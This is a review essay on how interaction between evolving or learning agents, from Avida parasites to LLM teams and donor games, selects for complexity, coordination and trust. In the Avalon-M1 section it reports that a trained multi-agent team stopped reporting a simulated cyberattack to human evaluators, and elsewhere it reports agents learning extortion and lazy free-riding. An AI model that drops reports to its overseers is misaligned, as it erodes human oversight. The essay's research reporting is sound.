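*Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) separates the effects of adaptation and variety most clearly. It studies hosts and parasites in Avida, a program in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. A host must perform at least one of nine logical functions to obtain the resources for copying itself. A parasite that performs one of the same functions can infect the host and then takes 80% of its processing time. A host can therefore avoid infection by switching to a function that the parasites lack.

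The researchers measured a function's complexity by the number of basic operations it requires, from one for the simplest to five for the most complex, which checks whether two digits are equal. More complex functions earned no extra resources. Even so, hosts evolved the most complex function in 17 of 50 populations with coevolving parasites, and in none of 50 without parasites.

A good fixed reward can also produce this function. In an earlier Avida study without parasites, 23 of 50 populations evolved it when harder functions earned more processing time. But with a fixed reward, someone has to work out which intermediate steps to reward, whereas the parasites made harder functions worthwhile without that planning.

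To find out which property of the parasites mattered, Zaman and colleagues tried three other arrangements. In the first, they took the mix of parasites from halfway through a coevolving run and kept it fixed. In the second, they replayed the changes in the parasite population from an earlier run, so hosts faced a varied and changing set of parasites that did not respond to them. In the third, hosts and parasites took turns adapting, but the researchers kept only one type of each at every step.

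The last column below, calculated from the study's test statistics, gives the approximate chance that hosts from a randomly chosen population in each treatment would be more complex than hosts from a randomly chosen population without parasites. A value of 50% means no difference.

| Parasites | Varied | Respond to these hosts | Chance of greater complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coevolving | Yes | Yes | 92% |
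| Frozen mix | Yes | No | 68% |
| Replayed from an earlier run | Yes | No | 62% |
| One type at a time | No | Yes | 50% |

Variety and adaptation together had by far the largest effect. Variety alone had some effect, and adaptation alone had almost none. A population with coevolving parasites would evolve greater complexity than one with frozen or replayed parasites about 78% of the time. The replayed parasites also changed, so a changing environment can't explain this gap. It depended on parasites responding to the hosts they were actually infecting.

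Variety mattered because it gave the parasite population a kind of memory. Individual parasites could often perform four or five functions, including some that few hosts still used. A host that returned to an old function was likely to be infected again, so it could escape only by finding a new and usually harder one. With only one type of parasite at a time, most of this memory disappeared. The growing list of past champions in Digital Red Queen serves a similar purpose, which may be why a longer list reduced cycling.

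The replay test would be fairly easy to adapt for language models. A researcher could save every version of a model during self-play, then train a copy of the original model against those versions in the same order, with the same number of moves to learn from. The copy would face equally strong and varied opponents, but they wouldn't adapt to it. If the copy learned just as much, the benefit of self-play would come from the sequence of opponents it generates, and a developer could reuse that sequence without an adaptive opponent.

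## How working towards a shared goal selects for fitting in with partners

Most of the experiments so far set agents against each other. Agents that want the same outcome also put one another under selection pressure, because an action often works only if it fits a partner's action, as when drivers choose a side of the road.

Suppose a population has two conventions, A and B, and each agent in a pair earns 1 if both use the same convention and 0 otherwise. If a share x of the population uses A, then agents using A earn x on average and agents using B earn 1 − x. A's advantage is 2x − 1, so by the replicator equation its share changes at the rate x(1 − x)(2x − 1).

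| Share using A | A's advantage | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.048 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.096 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.010 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

A's share grows slowly near an even split, fastest when about 79% of agents use A, and not at all once everyone does. As in the stag hunt, selection for whichever option is already ahead gets stronger as partners adapt.

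The more common convention may be the worse one. If matching on A earns a reward of 1 and matching on B earns only 0.5, A still dies out when fewer than a third of the agents use it at the start.

### Agents that fit only their training partners

*ConventionPlay* (2026) defines a convention as a feature of two agents' joint behaviour that, once known, is enough for them to coordinate. English and French are examples. Researchers find out which agents share a convention through cross-play, where they pair agents from separate training runs and compare the scores with those from self-play. A large gap means the agents have learned habits that work only with their own training partners.

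*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) shows how agents can learn habits that work only with familiar partners. Two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If both choose the same lever, they score 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. An agent that practises with itself settles on one of the nine and scores 1 every time. A separately trained agent will probably have settled on a different one, so together they usually score nothing. Strangers who pick among the nine at random score 0.11 on average. With a stranger, the best choice is the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that stands out, but training for the highest score with a familiar partner never selects it.

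Their remedy, other-play, randomly relabels the interchangeable parts of the game for each player before every practice round. One player's lever 3 might be the other's lever 8, so always choosing lever 3 no longer helps them match. Agents trained this way chose the 0.9 lever, both in training and with partners they had not trained with.

Researchers often test the idea on Hanabi, a card game in which players together build five stacks, one per colour, for up to 25 points. Players can see everyone's cards except their own, so they depend on hints. According to *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), self-play can produce superhuman teams, but the agents easily learn private codes. For example, the hint "blue" might come to mean "play your leftmost card", which a new partner wouldn't understand.

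Other-play discourages arbitrary colour codes because the colours are interchangeable. The ranks are not, since each stack has to go up in order, so codes based on rank can survive. The other-play agent in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) almost always points out a playable card by its rank. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) goes further and trains agents that, in their simplest version, use no conventions at all. These are the average scores in three-player games:

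| Training method | With its own training partners | With separately trained agents | With a bot that imitates people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 23.98 | 17.36 | 12.18 |
| Off-belief learning | 20.52 | 20.41 | 13.10 |

The off-belief agents score almost as well with unfamiliar partners trained the same way as they do with familiar ones, but with familiar partners they score about 3.5 points lower than the other method's agents. Neither method comes close to those scores when paired with the bot that imitates people.

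Other-play also depends on developers agreeing to use it. If they do, small differences in their code may not matter much. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, compared 11 versions of other-play in the cooperative card game Yokai. Separately trained agents averaged 4.89 with partners trained with the same version and 4.85 with partners trained with a different one.

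In some tasks, agents don't develop private conventions. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), simulated drivers that learned through self-play did about as well with drivers from other training runs as with copies of themselves. Perhaps driving involves fewer arbitrary choices than card games do.

### Followers and leaders

Another remedy is to train agents with a variety of partners. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) does this in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, by selecting challenging combinations of kitchen and partner. In all five test kitchens, its agents worked better with unfamiliar partners than agents trained with the other methods tested. Two of those methods, which selected situations where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score, did worse than random selection. The paper attributes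 this to the criterion being unsuitable for cooperation.

Training with varied partners can select for following or leading, depending on whether the partners adapt. *ConventionPlay* points out that if each partner sticks to one convention, the learner becomes a follower, matching whatever convention its partner uses. But when the partner can adapt too, a follower may miss the chance to use a better convention. *ConventionPlay* therefore trains agents with partners that can switch between a limited number of conventions, and the agents learn to steer each partner towards the best convention that partner can follow.

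### When adapting slowly pays

An agent that adapts quickly to a stubborn partner may end up cooperating on the partner's terms. *The Red King Effect* (Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2003) found a version of this in mutualisms, which are relationships that benefit two species. Ants, for example, protect some caterpillars from parasites in return for sugary food. Both species gain, but their interests conflict over how much food the caterpillars provide, so this is a mixed-motive game. In such games, the species that evolves more slowly can get the larger share of the benefits, whereas the Red Queen's race favours fast evolution.

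Gokhale and Traulsen (2013), in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games*, explain the effect with a game between members of two species:

- If both are generous, each gets 1.5.
- If only one is generous, it gets 1 and the selfish one gets 2.
- If both are selfish, neither gets anything.

Individuals do better by being generous when less than two-thirds of the other species is generous, and by being selfish when more of it is. Evolution therefore usually leads to one generous species and one selfish species, and the selfish species benefits more.

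Suppose both species start out half generous. Selection initially makes both more generous, but the faster-evolving species becomes more than two-thirds generous first. The slower species then has mostly generous partners, so selection makes it selfish. If one species evolves extremely fast relative to the other, the slower one gets the better deal from two-thirds of all possible starting points. Bergstrom and Lachmann compare evolving slowly to negotiating with one's hands tied, because having one's hands tied makes threats more credible.

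The effect depends heavily on how many individuals interact. When twenty interact instead of two, the tipping point falls from 67% generous individuals to about 6%, and the faster-evolving species wins from most starting points. *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects in mutualisms* (Gao, Li and Wang, 2015) finds that rewards or unequal payoffs can also reverse the result.

*The Red Queen and King in finite populations* (Veller, Hayward and colleagues, 2017) examines the long-run effect of rare mutations that occasionally shift the populations from one arrangement to the other. In the game above, the population under stronger selection then does better in the long run. Weaker selection is a long-run advantage only if both species do better under either division of labour than under none. Generation time makes no long-run difference in either case.

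In the University of Washington's *In mutually beneficial relationship slowest evolving species gains upper hand* (2002), Bergstrom said he did not expect natural selection to favour slow evolution itself. If the model applies to AI agents, a company that rarely updates its negotiating agent might get better terms from agents that learn quickly, but this is speculation.

### One reward for the whole team

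As a team grows, its shared reward carries less information about any one agent's contribution. Suppose the reward is the sum of ten agents' contributions, which are independent and have equal variance. The variances of independent quantities add up, so each agent accounts for a tenth of the variance in the reward. The other nine tenths is noise in that agent's learning signal.

The noise from teammates doesn't change an agent's average policy gradient, which is the covariance between the reward and the agent's own score function. Its teammates' independent contributions add nothing to this covariance. But the agent needs about ten times as many games to estimate the gradient equally well. GRPO also shrinks the average gradient to about a third of its size, because it divides by the standard deviation of the reward, which is 3.2 times as large for the team as for one agent's contribution.

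Teams may also develop lazy agents, which contribute almost nothing while a teammate does the work. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, observed this when one language model acted as both a planner, which decided how to approach a maths problem, and a worker, which carried out the steps. After training, the worker often copied or summarised the planner's text, or left its answer blank. The pair scored 74.4 on MATH500, a set of maths problems, compared with 75.0 before training.

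The worker had the same reward as the planner and gained nothing for itself by doing less, so this isn't free-riding in the usual sense. Zhang and colleagues traced part of the problem to the training formula, which averages over the turns in a conversation. Each turn in a two-turn conversation therefore gets twice the weight of a turn in a four-turn one. Conversations with a lazy worker tended to be shorter, so training reinforced them more strongly when they led to the right answer.

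Removing the averaging helped but didn't solve the problem. The researchers also gave credit for steps that influenced what came next and trained the worker to discard misleading earlier work and start again. With these changes the score rose to 78.4.

A more general way to recover an individual signal is to subtract a counterfactual baseline, the reward the team would have earned without the agent, from the team's actual reward. In the example with ten contributors, the difference is exactly the agent's own contribution, so the noise from the other nine disappears.

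Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) applied this to pairs of language models in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*. One model, the Thinker, reasons about a problem, and the other, the Solver, answers it. The Solver also answers alone, and the Thinker earns credit only if its reasoning improved the result. Compared with a shared reward under GRPO, this method raised MATH500 scores by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points for the four models tested. On AMC23, the change ranged from a gain of 15 points to a loss of 12.5. The comparison slightly favours the method because it used more computation than the shared reward.

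Li and colleagues argue that counterfactual credit discourages free-riding. But they prove that a baseline that doesn't depend on the agent's own actions leaves the average gradient unchanged. Any benefit must therefore come from reduced noise or from how the algorithm rescales the credit afterwards.

Language models make counterfactuals unusually easy to test, because a team's state can consist entirely of text. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) changes a reply at a chosen point in a conversation, reruns the conversation from there and compares the outcomes. Other methods reward useful behaviour directly. Zong and colleagues describe WaltzRL, which rewards a critic only when its suggestions improve its partner's next response. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) separately rewards sharing information, asking for it and answering privately,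 applying each reward to the relevant part of a response.

### A team of nine with no individual credit

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained one language model with 120 billion parameters to play a whole team, with a chief executive and up to eight specialists who exchanged messages and shared files. Everything the agents wrote got the same credit, based on the team's total reward, with no attempt to separate their contributions.

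Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. The share of teams in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60%. The share in which agents reviewed one another's work rose from 40% to 67%.

Two features may have kept the noise manageable. Each update drew on at least 200 groups of 16 attempts, which averages out much of the luck. All the agents also had the same parameters, so each attempt provided up to nine samples of any habit they shared.

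The training seems to have selected for teamwork. The model did better with eight specialists than alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks. Nemotron 3 Super, which NVIDIA trained from the same base model, did worse in the same kind of team than alone on 12 of the 16. However, a single Avalon agent that could write as much text as the whole team achieved about four-fifths of the team's gain. The team's clearer advantage was speed, since it needed about a third of the time.

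These results don't show how much the teammates' adaptation contributed. Zarov and colleagues didn't compare their method with training one agent alongside frozen teammates, which is how the developers of the model Kimi K2.5 trained its coordinator. They also penalised teams for hiring fewer specialists than allowed, so some of the pressure to work in a team came directly from the designers.

As the agents became more helpful within the team, they became less willing to rely on others elsewhere. In an eight-player stag hunt that succeeded only if at least six players chose stag, the share choosing stag fell from 98% to 56% during training. In their written reasoning, agents increasingly mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff for not choosing stag, but they didn't mention self-interest more often. In a game where players could contribute to a common fund, average contributions peaked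 at 81% and ended at about half. When players could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout.

The agents also became less likely to involve people outside the team. At every stage of training, they refused to take part in a simulated cyberattack, but the share of runs in which any of them reported it to the human evaluators fell from 77% to zero. Zarov and colleagues suggest this may be because training never rewarded reporting to outsiders, though they haven't tested that explanation.

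### Cooperation within groups that compete

The Avalon agents lost nothing individually by helping their team, but an animal that helps its group has to put in its own effort. Selection within the group can therefore favour free-riders. In *Collective action and the collaborative brain*, Gavrilets (2015) used a mathematical model to study how an ability to collaborate could evolve despite this.

In the model, group members choose how much effort to make, bear the burden of their own effort and share the reward equally. Their collaborative ability, α, determines how well their efforts combine. When α is close to 0, the group is only as effective as its hardest-working member. When eight members make equal efforts, the group is 2.8 times as effective as one member if α is 0.5, 8 times if it is 1, and 23 times if it is 1.5.

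Gavrilets compared two kinds of challenge. In one, "us versus nature" games such as defence against predators, success depends on how much effort the group makes in absolute terms. If the benefit was too small relative to the effort required, nobody contributed. If it was larger but members collaborated poorly, about one member per group did the work and the rest free-rode. Selection also acted against greater collaborative ability when members made very little effort, because there was little effort to combine.

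In "us versus them" games, groups compete for resources such as territory, and each group's share depends on its effort relative to that of other groups. Even a small effort is worthwhile when rivals make almost none, but as rivals work harder, a group must do more to keep its share. Groups always made some effort in these games, and collaborative ability evolved under a much wider range of conditions. For groups of eight, the simplest version of the model predicts that collaborative ability will evolve if each unit of it (α) reduces an individual's fitness by less than about 30%. If the reduction is too large, most members free-ride even during conflicts.

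Gavrilets concludes that conflict between groups probably first led human ancestors to evolve the ability to collaborate, which they later used for tasks such as hunting. The model deliberately leaves out language, culture and social institutions, so it is stronger evidence that collaboration could have evolved this way than that it did.

The two games come close to comparing fixed and adaptive opponents, because rival groups raise their efforts over time while the demands of nature stay the same. They support a more specific version of Hammond and colleagues' hypothesis, in which the need to cooperate selects for collaborative ability more strongly when groups also have to compete. GRPO creates a mild form of this competition by rewarding a team for doing better than other attempts at the same task. If the agents share all rewards and lose nothing individually by contributing, the competition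 between attempts can favour teamwork without the incentive to free-ride that Gavrilets built into his model.

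## How deciding whom to trust selects for memory and strategy

Teammates who share one reward gain nothing by exploiting each other. When their interests only partly overlap, an agent also has to judge whether a partner will cooperate in return, which requires memory.

The standard example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time, in each round, whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 6 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 7 and the cooperator gets 1. In any single round, defecting gives a player 1 more point than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Over many rounds, a conditional strategy can do better than always defecting. The best known is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Over ten rounds, two tit-for-tat players get 60 points each,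 but a player who always defects gets only 25 against a tit-for-tat player.

The value of remembering the partner's last move depends on the rest of the population. The table shows payoffs from ten-round matches in a population of only tit-for-tat players and constant defectors, along with the payoff of a newcomer who always cooperates.

| Share playing tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat's lead over the better alternative |
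|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 | −1.0 |
| 5% | 21.1 | 12.5 | 20.3 | 0.8 |
| 22% | 28.0 | 21.0 | 21.1 | 6.9 |
| 50% | 39.5 | 35.0 | 22.5 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 55.9 | 55.0 | 24.5 | 0.9 |
| 100% | 60.0 | 60.0 | 25.0 | 0 |

Memory is most useful when about a fifth of the population is willing to cooperate and the rest would exploit anyone who trusted them blindly. It is useless among constant defectors, because there is nobody to cooperate with, and once everyone plays tit-for-tat, because nobody defects.

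### Networks that pay for their neurons

According to the social intelligence hypothesis, the demands of living with others drove the evolution of advanced intelligence in humans and other primates, and in some whales, dolphins and birds. This could explain why humans evolved a brain that uses about 20% of the body's oxygen but makes up only 2% of its weight.

McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012) tested in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence* whether decisions about cooperation could create such a pressure by themselves. They simulated populations of 50 small neural networks. Each network took its own payoff and its opponent's payoff from the previous round as input, and produced a probability of cooperating in the next round. Between input and output, it could have up to ten computing neurons and up to ten memory neurons, with each memory neuron storing the previous state of one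 computing neuron. A network with none of these neurons repeated its first move for the whole match.

In every generation, each network played all the others. Its fitness was its average payoff per round minus a penalty for every neuron. Fitter networks left more offspring, and mutations changed the strength of connections and added or removed neurons. McNally and colleagues ran ten simulations of 50,000 generations each with the prisoner's dilemma above, and ten more with the Snowdrift Game, in which cooperating is the better reply to a defector. They measured selection for intelligence in each generation as the covariance between fitness and the number of neurons.

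Conditional strategies appeared without anyone designing them. Some resembled tit-for-tat, and others resembled Pavlov, a strategy that repeats its last move if that move scored well. Many used several rounds of history. For example, some networks retaliated only after two defections, and some cooperated at first and then switched to defection.

Selection for intelligence was strongest when cooperation rose above its level in the one-shot game. That level is zero in the prisoner's dilemma, and selection peaked as cooperation increased from there. In the Snowdrift Game it is 23% of moves, and selection peaked slightly above that. This agrees with the calculation for tit-for-tat, in which memory was most valuable in a population with some cooperators and many defectors.

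### An arms race that needs some cooperation to start

Conditional strategies also made greater complexity worthwhile for other networks. In the Snowdrift Game, selection for intelligence rose with the share of networks resembling tit-for-tat (a correlation of 0.20) and with the share resembling Pavlov (0.24). McNally and colleagues call this a Machiavellian arms race. A network that remembers more can recognise what kind of opponent it faces and adjust, which favours opponents that are harder to recognise. Because the best reply kept changing, no single strategy drove the process.

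In the prisoner's dilemma, having more tit-for-tat and Pavlov players went with stronger selection for intelligence only when cooperation was common. The correlations were 0.55 and 0.32 when at least half of all moves were cooperative, but −0.09 and −0.05 when fewer were. A network that looks for cooperative partners gains nothing until there are some to find, and the prisoner's dilemma, unlike the Snowdrift Game, doesn't always have any. When cooperation was low, the complex networks that increased selection for intelligence were meaner ones, whose behaviour was closest to constant defection. As cooperation spread, kinder conditional strategies became the ones that increased this selection.

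Selection for intelligence weakened once nearly all the networks cooperated, because those that cooperated unconditionally did just as well without the fitness penalty for extra neurons. As these unconditional cooperators spread, they allowed defectors and false cooperators to invade, cooperation collapsed, and the cycle could begin again. More intelligent populations therefore had more extreme levels of cooperation, both high and low, but did not cooperate more on average. In the prisoner's dilemma, average cooperation fell as intelligence rose. McNally and colleagues suggest that close kinship could similarly hinder the evolution of intelligence by making unconditional cooperation universal.

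The simulation is good evidence that choosing when to cooperate can select for larger networks even when every neuron carries a fitness penalty. It is weaker evidence about the size of the effect, because the covariance also grows with the variation in network size. A mixture of conditional and unconditional strategies contains both large and small networks, so part of the arms race may reflect greater variation rather than a greater benefit from intelligence. The simulation also lacked a comparison with a fixed population of opponents, which would have shown how much of the selection pressure came from the opponents' adaptation.

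Mistakes give agents another reason to remember more. If one tit-for-tat player defects by accident, the other retaliates, and the two can keep punishing each other indefinitely. A player that looks back two rounds can overlook a single defection. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* (Li, Deb Nath and Al-amin, 2026) simulated 100 players who made the wrong move 2% of the time. Strategies with two rounds of memory made up 61% of the final population, and 81% of moves were cooperative. When the error rate exceeded about 15%, cooperation collapsed because players could no longer infer a partner's intentions well enough from its past moves.

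### Partners that learn

In these simulations, each agent keeps the same strategy all its life, and only the population adapts. When two agents learn, each can also influence how the other learns.

A naive learner treats its partner as part of a fixed environment. It changes its own parameters in whatever direction would raise its reward if the partner kept behaving as it does now. In a prisoner's dilemma that direction is often towards defection, and two naive learners regularly end up defecting against each other. A learning-aware agent allows for the partner's adaptation. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced the best-known early method, LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), in 2018. If V is the agent's expected reward, the difference is:

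- naive learner: raise V(own parameters, partner's parameters)
- learning-aware agent: raise V(own parameters, partner's parameters + partner's next update)

The partner's next update depends on what the agent does now. An agent that calculates this dependence can choose behaviour that teaches the partner to cooperate, even if the agent does worse in the short run.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes two drawbacks of such methods. Some, like LOLA, have to assume that the partner follows a particular learning rule, which is inconsistent if the partner is learning-aware too. Others drop this assumption and optimise over many of the partner's updates, but they require some agents to learn quickly and naively while others update slowly and learn to steer them.

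Learning-aware agents start out exploitative because the best strategy against a naive learner is extortion, which means rewarding it just enough that it keeps cooperating while taking the larger share. The most common payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma are 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for the cooperator it exploits. With these payoffs, an extortioner that defects in a quarter of the rounds against a fully cooperative partner averages 3.5 per round and leaves the partner 2.25. If the extortioner punishes anything less than full cooperation, the partner does best to keep cooperating, since mutual defection would bring it only 1.

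Naive learners make extortion worth learning, but when two extortioners meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation. Earlier work by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, which Weis and colleagues build on, concluded that this mutual pressure is why cooperation emerges from a mixed population.

Weis and colleagues obtained the same result without any mechanism designed for learning awareness. They trained agents to play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, with access to all previous rounds before each move. Each agent played half its matches against another learning agent and half against simple opponents that never learned. Each simple opponent had five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The agents weren't told which kind of opponent they faced, so they had to work it out from the opponent's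 moves.

The agents learned to cooperate with one another under both training algorithms tested. They defected against one another instead when the researchers either told them at the start of each match whom they were facing, or removed the simple opponents and trained them only against another learner.

The researchers then took the process apart:

1. An agent trained only against the simple opponents learned to identify each one during a match and switch to the best reply. This is in-context learning, since the agent's behaviour changes with what it has just seen while its parameters stay the same.
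2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, because the frozen agent kept adjusting to whatever it met.
3. They trained two extortioners against each other. Both became more cooperative, within matches and from one match to the next.

Adapting quickly therefore made an agent exploitable, as happens to the faster-evolving species in the Red King effect. It also made cooperation possible, because an agent that never responds can't be taught to cooperate.

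The two changes that led to defection are the most useful part of the experiment for Hammond and colleagues' hypothesis, because they show that a learning partner was not enough to select for cooperation. The clearer test is the one in which agents knew whom they were facing, since it kept the full variety of opponents and removed only the need to identify them. The test without simple opponents also left out some preliminary training on their games, so variety may not explain all of that difference. In both cases, the pressure on agents to work out what kind of partner they had seems to have mattered as much as the partner's own learning. However, these were small networks playing a single game, and language models start out with in-context learning.

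### A donor game across generations

Many people deal with strangers they will never meet again, but they can still decide whom to trust if they know how those strangers have treated others. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) studied whether language models would develop it over several generations.

Their donor game had 12 agents, running on the same model, who each began with 10 units of a resource. In every round the agents met in pairs. One agent in each pair, the donor, decided how much to give, and the other received twice that amount. The game lasted 12 rounds, though the agents didn't know this, and no pair met twice.

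Reputation requires more memory than direct reciprocity. If Ann gave Bob nothing, she may be selfish, or she may have been punishing Bob for his own selfishness. A donor deciding whether to give to Ann can only tell which by knowing what Bob did before. Donors in the experiment therefore saw the recipient's last donation, the previous donation by whoever had received it, and one more donation further back in the same chain.

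At the end of each game, the six agents with the most resources survived. Six new agents replaced the rest, and each wrote its own strategy after reading the survivors' strategies and scores. Each run lasted ten generations, with five runs per model.

Only the Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became reliably richer on average, which in this game means they cooperated more. GPT-4o agents gave less and less, and Gemini 1.5 Flash agents showed no reliable change. Two of the five Claude runs also failed. Their first generations donated an average of 44% and 47% of the donor's resources, compared with 50% to 54% in the three successful runs. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population can't recover if its initial cooperation is below some threshold. Too little initial cooperation also stopped the kinder strategies in the prisoner's dilemma of McNally and colleagues.

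The strategies also grew more elaborate. One first-generation Claude agent planned to donate 40% first and then match the average of the donations it could see. By the tenth generation, an agent weighted those donations at 76%, 19% and 5%, with a special rule for recipients who had given less than 24%. When donors could see only one step of history, cooperation grew less with Claude and not at all with Gemini. So the longer history was useful, either for judging recipients or for estimating the population's generosity.

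Some of the added complexity did nothing. The same tenth-generation strategy included a rule to donate more near the end of the game, even though agents never knew when it would end. A longer strategy isn't necessarily more capable, and survivors can pass on useless rules along with useful ones.

In another version, donors could spend some of their own resources to destroy twice that amount of the recipient's. Claude agents used this option in 0.06% of encounters and ended up richer than without it, while Gemini agents used it in 14% and ended up much poorer.

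### Was it selection?

In this experiment, a language model read the survivors' advice and wrote a new strategy for each new agent rather than copying theirs, so the model's own leanings could have changed the population in every generation. In the terms of the Price equation, some of the change may be due to transmission rather than selection, a possibility Vallinder and Hughes also raise. In their best Claude run, newcomers were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, while in the best GPT-4o run they were often less generous. There are also signs of selection, since survivors were more generous than eliminated agents in six generations of the Claude run, though in only two of the GPT-4o run.

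A control without selection would help separate the two effects. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included one in an experiment on arithmetic. Each population had 20 agents that differed only in their prompts, and a language model created each replacement agent by rewriting a survivor's prompt. When wrong answers could bankrupt an agent, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. When the researchers removed agents at random, it still rose from 38% to 67%. With ten runs, the second increase could be due to chance, but it is about half as large as the first. In a donor game, a similar increase without selection would look like the evolution of trust.

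*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) also criticizes the game itself, pointing out that it has a finite number of rounds, so cooperation is not an equilibrium. Vallinder and Hughes hid the number of rounds so that agents could not reason backwards from the last one. But selection still acts on what agents earn, and giving in the last round always reduces the donor's earnings.

### Newer models in evolutionary tournaments

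Later experiments mostly use language models to write or choose strategies, then apply a standard evolutionary rule to determine which ones spread. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, did this with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, repeating the method of *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025). Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and turned them into code. Populations of 12 agents, each with one of the three attitudes, then evolved until only one attitude remained.

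The models wrote cooperative strategies that were good at choosing whom to trust. With the standard prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative strategies cooperated with one another in every round but with aggressive opponents in less than 3% of rounds, so aggressive strategies earned just over 1 point per round, while cooperative ones earned 3 among themselves. When each type of agent started in equal numbers, cooperative agents won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. Neutral agents narrowly came first in the other two, and they also cooperated with nearly everyone who cooperated with them.

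Errors took away much of this advantage, because retaliation works only if an agent can tell a betrayal from an accident. If attitudes made no difference, a population that began with eight aggressive agents out of 12 would end up entirely aggressive 67% of the time. Without errors, the figure was lower than that for all 12 combinations, and only 12% for Claude with its standard prompt. When each move had a 10% chance of being reversed, the figures ranged from 52% to 77%, so selection against aggression had almost disappeared on average.

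Better strategy also helped the exploiters. With all four models, aggressive agents earned more relative to cooperative ones when the models criticised and rewrote their own strategies. Claude's aggressive agents went from earning 61% of the cooperative agents' payoff to earning 91%. In balanced populations without errors, their win rate rose from 2% to 23%.

The length of a relationship also matters, because in theory memory is worth having only if agents meet often enough to use it. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports seven tournaments in which language models competed with each other and with classic strategies. One strategy, Bayesian, estimates what kind of opponent it faces after every move and plays the best reply. In a tournament with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, where matches had a 10% chance of ending after each round, Bayesian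 grew from 2 of the 24 agents to 7, more than any other. When the chance of ending was 75%, there was rarely any history to learn from, and Bayesian died out. Gemini then cooperated in only 2% of its moves and grew from 2 agents to 16, while GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96% and also died out. At 25%, the population didn't change. The overall pattern fits the theory, but the exact numbers mean little because Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, with models that are now old.

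Memory is of little use in large anonymous groups. In a simulation by Willis and colleagues, 512 users copied one another's AI models and instructions, and the agents could see how many others had cooperated but not who. In groups of four, 18% to 56% of users, depending on the game, ended up with instructions to act for the group. In groups of 64, 9% to 19% did, and the groups achieved 4% to 23% of the possible range of total payoffs. The researchers attribute the better results in small groups to chance clusters of cooperators, which do well together and attract imitators. Nobody has run the same games with identifiable players, which would show how much anonymity reduced cooperation.

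Selection can also favour one attitude over another without making agents better judges of their partners. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, six players had ten rounds to pay 120 units into a common pool or risk losing all their savings. Most of the five models tested paid about an equal share however likely the loss was. Four paid even when there was no risk, so paying only cost them money.

The models responded to their partners, but seldom in the most profitable way. In 1,000 games with partners that followed fixed rules, they played perfectly only 186 times, always in cases where an equal share was the best choice. When imitation then spread the more profitable models, the winner depended on the size of the population. With six agents, Qwen3-235B won. It contributed slightly less than its partners and often caused the whole group to fail. With 30 agents and a moderate or high risk,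 Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite won, and it almost always contributed exactly its share. In both cases imitation spread a model's existing behavior, and no agent learned anything about whom to trust.

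## When interaction weakens selection or leads nowhere

Hillis evolved sorting networks against test lists in 1990, but other researchers soon found that adaptive opponents don't reliably improve each other. *Substitution of the Fittest* (Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge, 2021) reviews how populations can cycle through the same strategies, specialise too narrowly or stop progressing. Similar problems affect game-playing agents, pricing software and language models.

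### Going in circles

An agent can beat its latest opponent every time and still make no overall progress, because it may forget how to beat earlier ones. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which describes a program for the strategy game StarCraft II, calls this forgetting the most obvious drawback of self-play.

How serious the problem is depends on the game. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, prove that any zero-sum game in which both sides have the same options is the sum of two parts. In the transitive part, every agent has a rating, and ratings alone determine the result:

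margin of v over w = rating of v − rating of w

In the cyclic part, each agent's margins average to zero over all possible opponents, so an agent that does better against some must do worse against others.

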